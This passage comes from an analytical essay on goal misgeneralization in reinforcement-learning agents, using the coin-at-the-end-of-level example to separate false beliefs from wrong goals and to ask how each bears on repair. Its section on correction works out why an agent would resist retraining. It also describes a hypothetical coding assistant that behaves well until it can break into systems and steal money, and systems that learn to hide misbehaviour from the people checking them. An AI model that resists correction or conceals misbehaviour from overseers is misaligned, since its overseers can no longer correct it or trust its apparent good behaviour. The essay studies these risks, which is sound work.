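More experience can also strengthen a false belief. Suppose an agent estimates the chance of finding the coin at the end with Laplace's rule, which puts the odds at n + 1 to 1 after n levels with the coin there. After 100 levels the odds are 101 to 1, and after 100,000 they are 100,001 to 1. The agent then gets independent glimpses of a coin on the ledge, each of which divides the odds by 20. Even if it reasons perfectly well, it will need two glimpses to think the ledge more likely after 100 levels, and four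 after 100,000.

If an agent has a faulty conception of its target, a better understanding will help only if it changes what steers the agent's actions. As Soares argues, an AI can understand what people mean by happiness without pursuing it.

Greater capability may even help with an agent that has the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better adversaries, able to find or create the rare levels where a trained agent goes wrong, but they offer this as a hope and have not demonstrated it. To test the whole claim directly, researchers could give some agents a false belief and others a wrong goal, then improve the agents' perception, planning and knowledge separately.

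### Whether an agent would accept correction

The two readings also suggest different attitudes to correction, though the experiments on coins, mazes and monsters don't test this. The coin agent had no memory and showed no sign of understanding that people could retrain it, so it couldn't welcome or resist correction.

Correcting an agent's beliefs is different from changing its goals. An agent has a reason to welcome factual correction if it wants the intended goal, knows it might be mistaken, and trusts the person correcting it. Suppose an agent values only the coin, at 10, and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the coin is at the right-hand end. It expects 6 from going right. If someone who knew the coin's location told the agent before it moved, it would expect 10, so the information is worth 4 to it. An agent that was certain, even mistakenly, that the coin was at the end would see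 no value in the information, and neither would an agent that wanted only to reach the end.

Retraining can threaten an agent's goal. If an agent wants to reach the right-hand end of each level and expects to play 100 more levels, it might expect a value of 10 from each, or 1,000 in total. If retraining would make it go to the coin instead, and the coin is at the end in only half the levels, it would expect to lose 500. This gives it a reason to resist if it understands what the retraining will do, cares about later levels, can interfere, and expects to lose less by resisting than by complying.

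*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a related argument about human override. An agent's incentive to avoid override comes from the goal it has actually acquired, which needn't be exotic. So even an agent with the intended goal could resist retraining. If it wanted the coin but was certain that coins were always at the end, it would expect retraining to send it away from them, and this false belief would make it resist.

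An agent is most likely to accept both kinds of correction if its goal is a report of what its designers want, like the shopper's copied card. If the agent recognizes that it could be wrong about their wishes, their attempt to change it is evidence that it is wrong. But it would have to care about their wishes, not just about approval from whoever is checking.

Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary programming assistant whose goal is to get people to click "merge" on its code. At first it writes good code, since that is the best way to get clicks. Once it understands that people would shut it down for misbehaving, it behaves well until it can break into other systems and steal money for bribes. Shah and colleagues consider the details implausible, but the assistant's understanding of its situation makes it harder to correct. Ngo and colleagues add that if people penalize only the misbehaviour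 they catch, such a system may learn to misbehave more subtly. Good behaviour after a penalty is therefore weaker evidence that a system has been repaired if the system understands how people test it.

### The sceptic's case

An engineer might object that none of this requires a theory of content. The two agents from the identical training runs have the same weights, so any edit that makes one go to the coin will do the same for the other. Even if a theory implies that only one of them misrepresents its target, that difference can't affect the repair.

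The successful repairs support this objection. Researchers moved the coin, lengthened the episodes and searched for levels with high regret, all without having to decide what any state in the network represented.

Shah and colleagues' flight-booking assistant makes the objection more vivid. It learns from two of Alice's past choices how much weight to give to price, stops and night flights, then books whichever flight has the highest weighted total:

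| | Price | Stops | Night flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own weights | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| The assistant's weights | 1 | −5 | 2 |

Both times, Alice took the only direct flight, which happened to be at night. Both sets of weights fit these choices, but the assistant now prefers expensive night flights. We could say that its weights misrepresent what Alice likes, or that they accurately express what the assistant likes. Either way, an engineer can fix the assistant by changing the 1 to −1 and the 2 to −3.

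In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trains agents whose policies are decision trees, sets of if-then rules that a person can read, and uses them in a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization. If one of the rules were "move right unless something is in the way", an engineer could see the problem and rewrite the rule without asking what the rule represented. Some neural networks may eventually be almost as easy to edit.

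The sceptic can also argue that any test that separates a false belief from a wrong goal relies on some difference in the agent's circuitry or behaviour. An engineer could work with that difference directly, without mentioning beliefs or goals.

Much of this is right. If two agents have the same weights, run in the same program and face the same situations, their different histories are no reason to edit them differently. Engineers can move a coin without first choosing between Millikan's and Neander's theories. A repair that works is useful even if nobody knows which fault it fixed.

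However, the weights don't determine what counts as a repair. Replacing 1 with −1 is correct because of what Alice wants, which the flight assistant's three numbers don't show. Similarly, if designers who rewarded the coin and designers who rewarded the cell saw identical agents running to the right-hand end, only the first group would want to change anything. The sceptic can fairly answer that the designers' wishes explain this difference, not the content of the agents' states. But then an engineer has to say which standard the agent failed, and the published definitions only partly specify one. Langosco and colleagues require the agent's reward in the new environment to be "low", and Friedl and colleagues require its policies to be "very suboptimal", but neither gives a figure.

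The description also affects what to test next. Two flight assistants could have the same three weights, while one keeps revising them as Alice makes new choices and the other has stopped learning. A single choice between a cheap direct flight by day and an expensive direct flight at night could begin to correct the first assistant's weights, and that assistant could keep adapting if her tastes changed. The second would need someone to edit its weights to correct them, and to edit them again each time her tastes changed. Calling the first assistant's weights "a record of what Alice likes" describes a real difference in the program around them, and helps identify the easier repair, which is to let the assistant learn from more of her choices.

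An engineer who suspects a false belief will try showing the agent the coin before training it further. She will also expect one correction to change several kinds of behaviour, because an agent can use the same belief in many plans. If the agent learns that the coin is on the ledge, it should stop running to the end, take a new route round the obstacles and wait for a moving platform that it used to ignore. The hypothesis of a false belief lets her predict these changes instead of only listing them after she sees them.

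Finally, the description of a fault affects how other people respond to it. "The agent failed to recognize the coin" could lead a team to work on its vision for months, when the network may have detected the coin all along. "The agent wanted the right-hand end" could persuade them that better vision would be pointless. Someone reporting the original experiment could instead write that the agent, after training only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, usually ran past visible coins placed elsewhere. They could add that moving right explains the runs better than stopping at the wall, though the tests didn't establish whether the network could recognize a displaced coin. They could also report that training new agents with displaced coins in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the problem.
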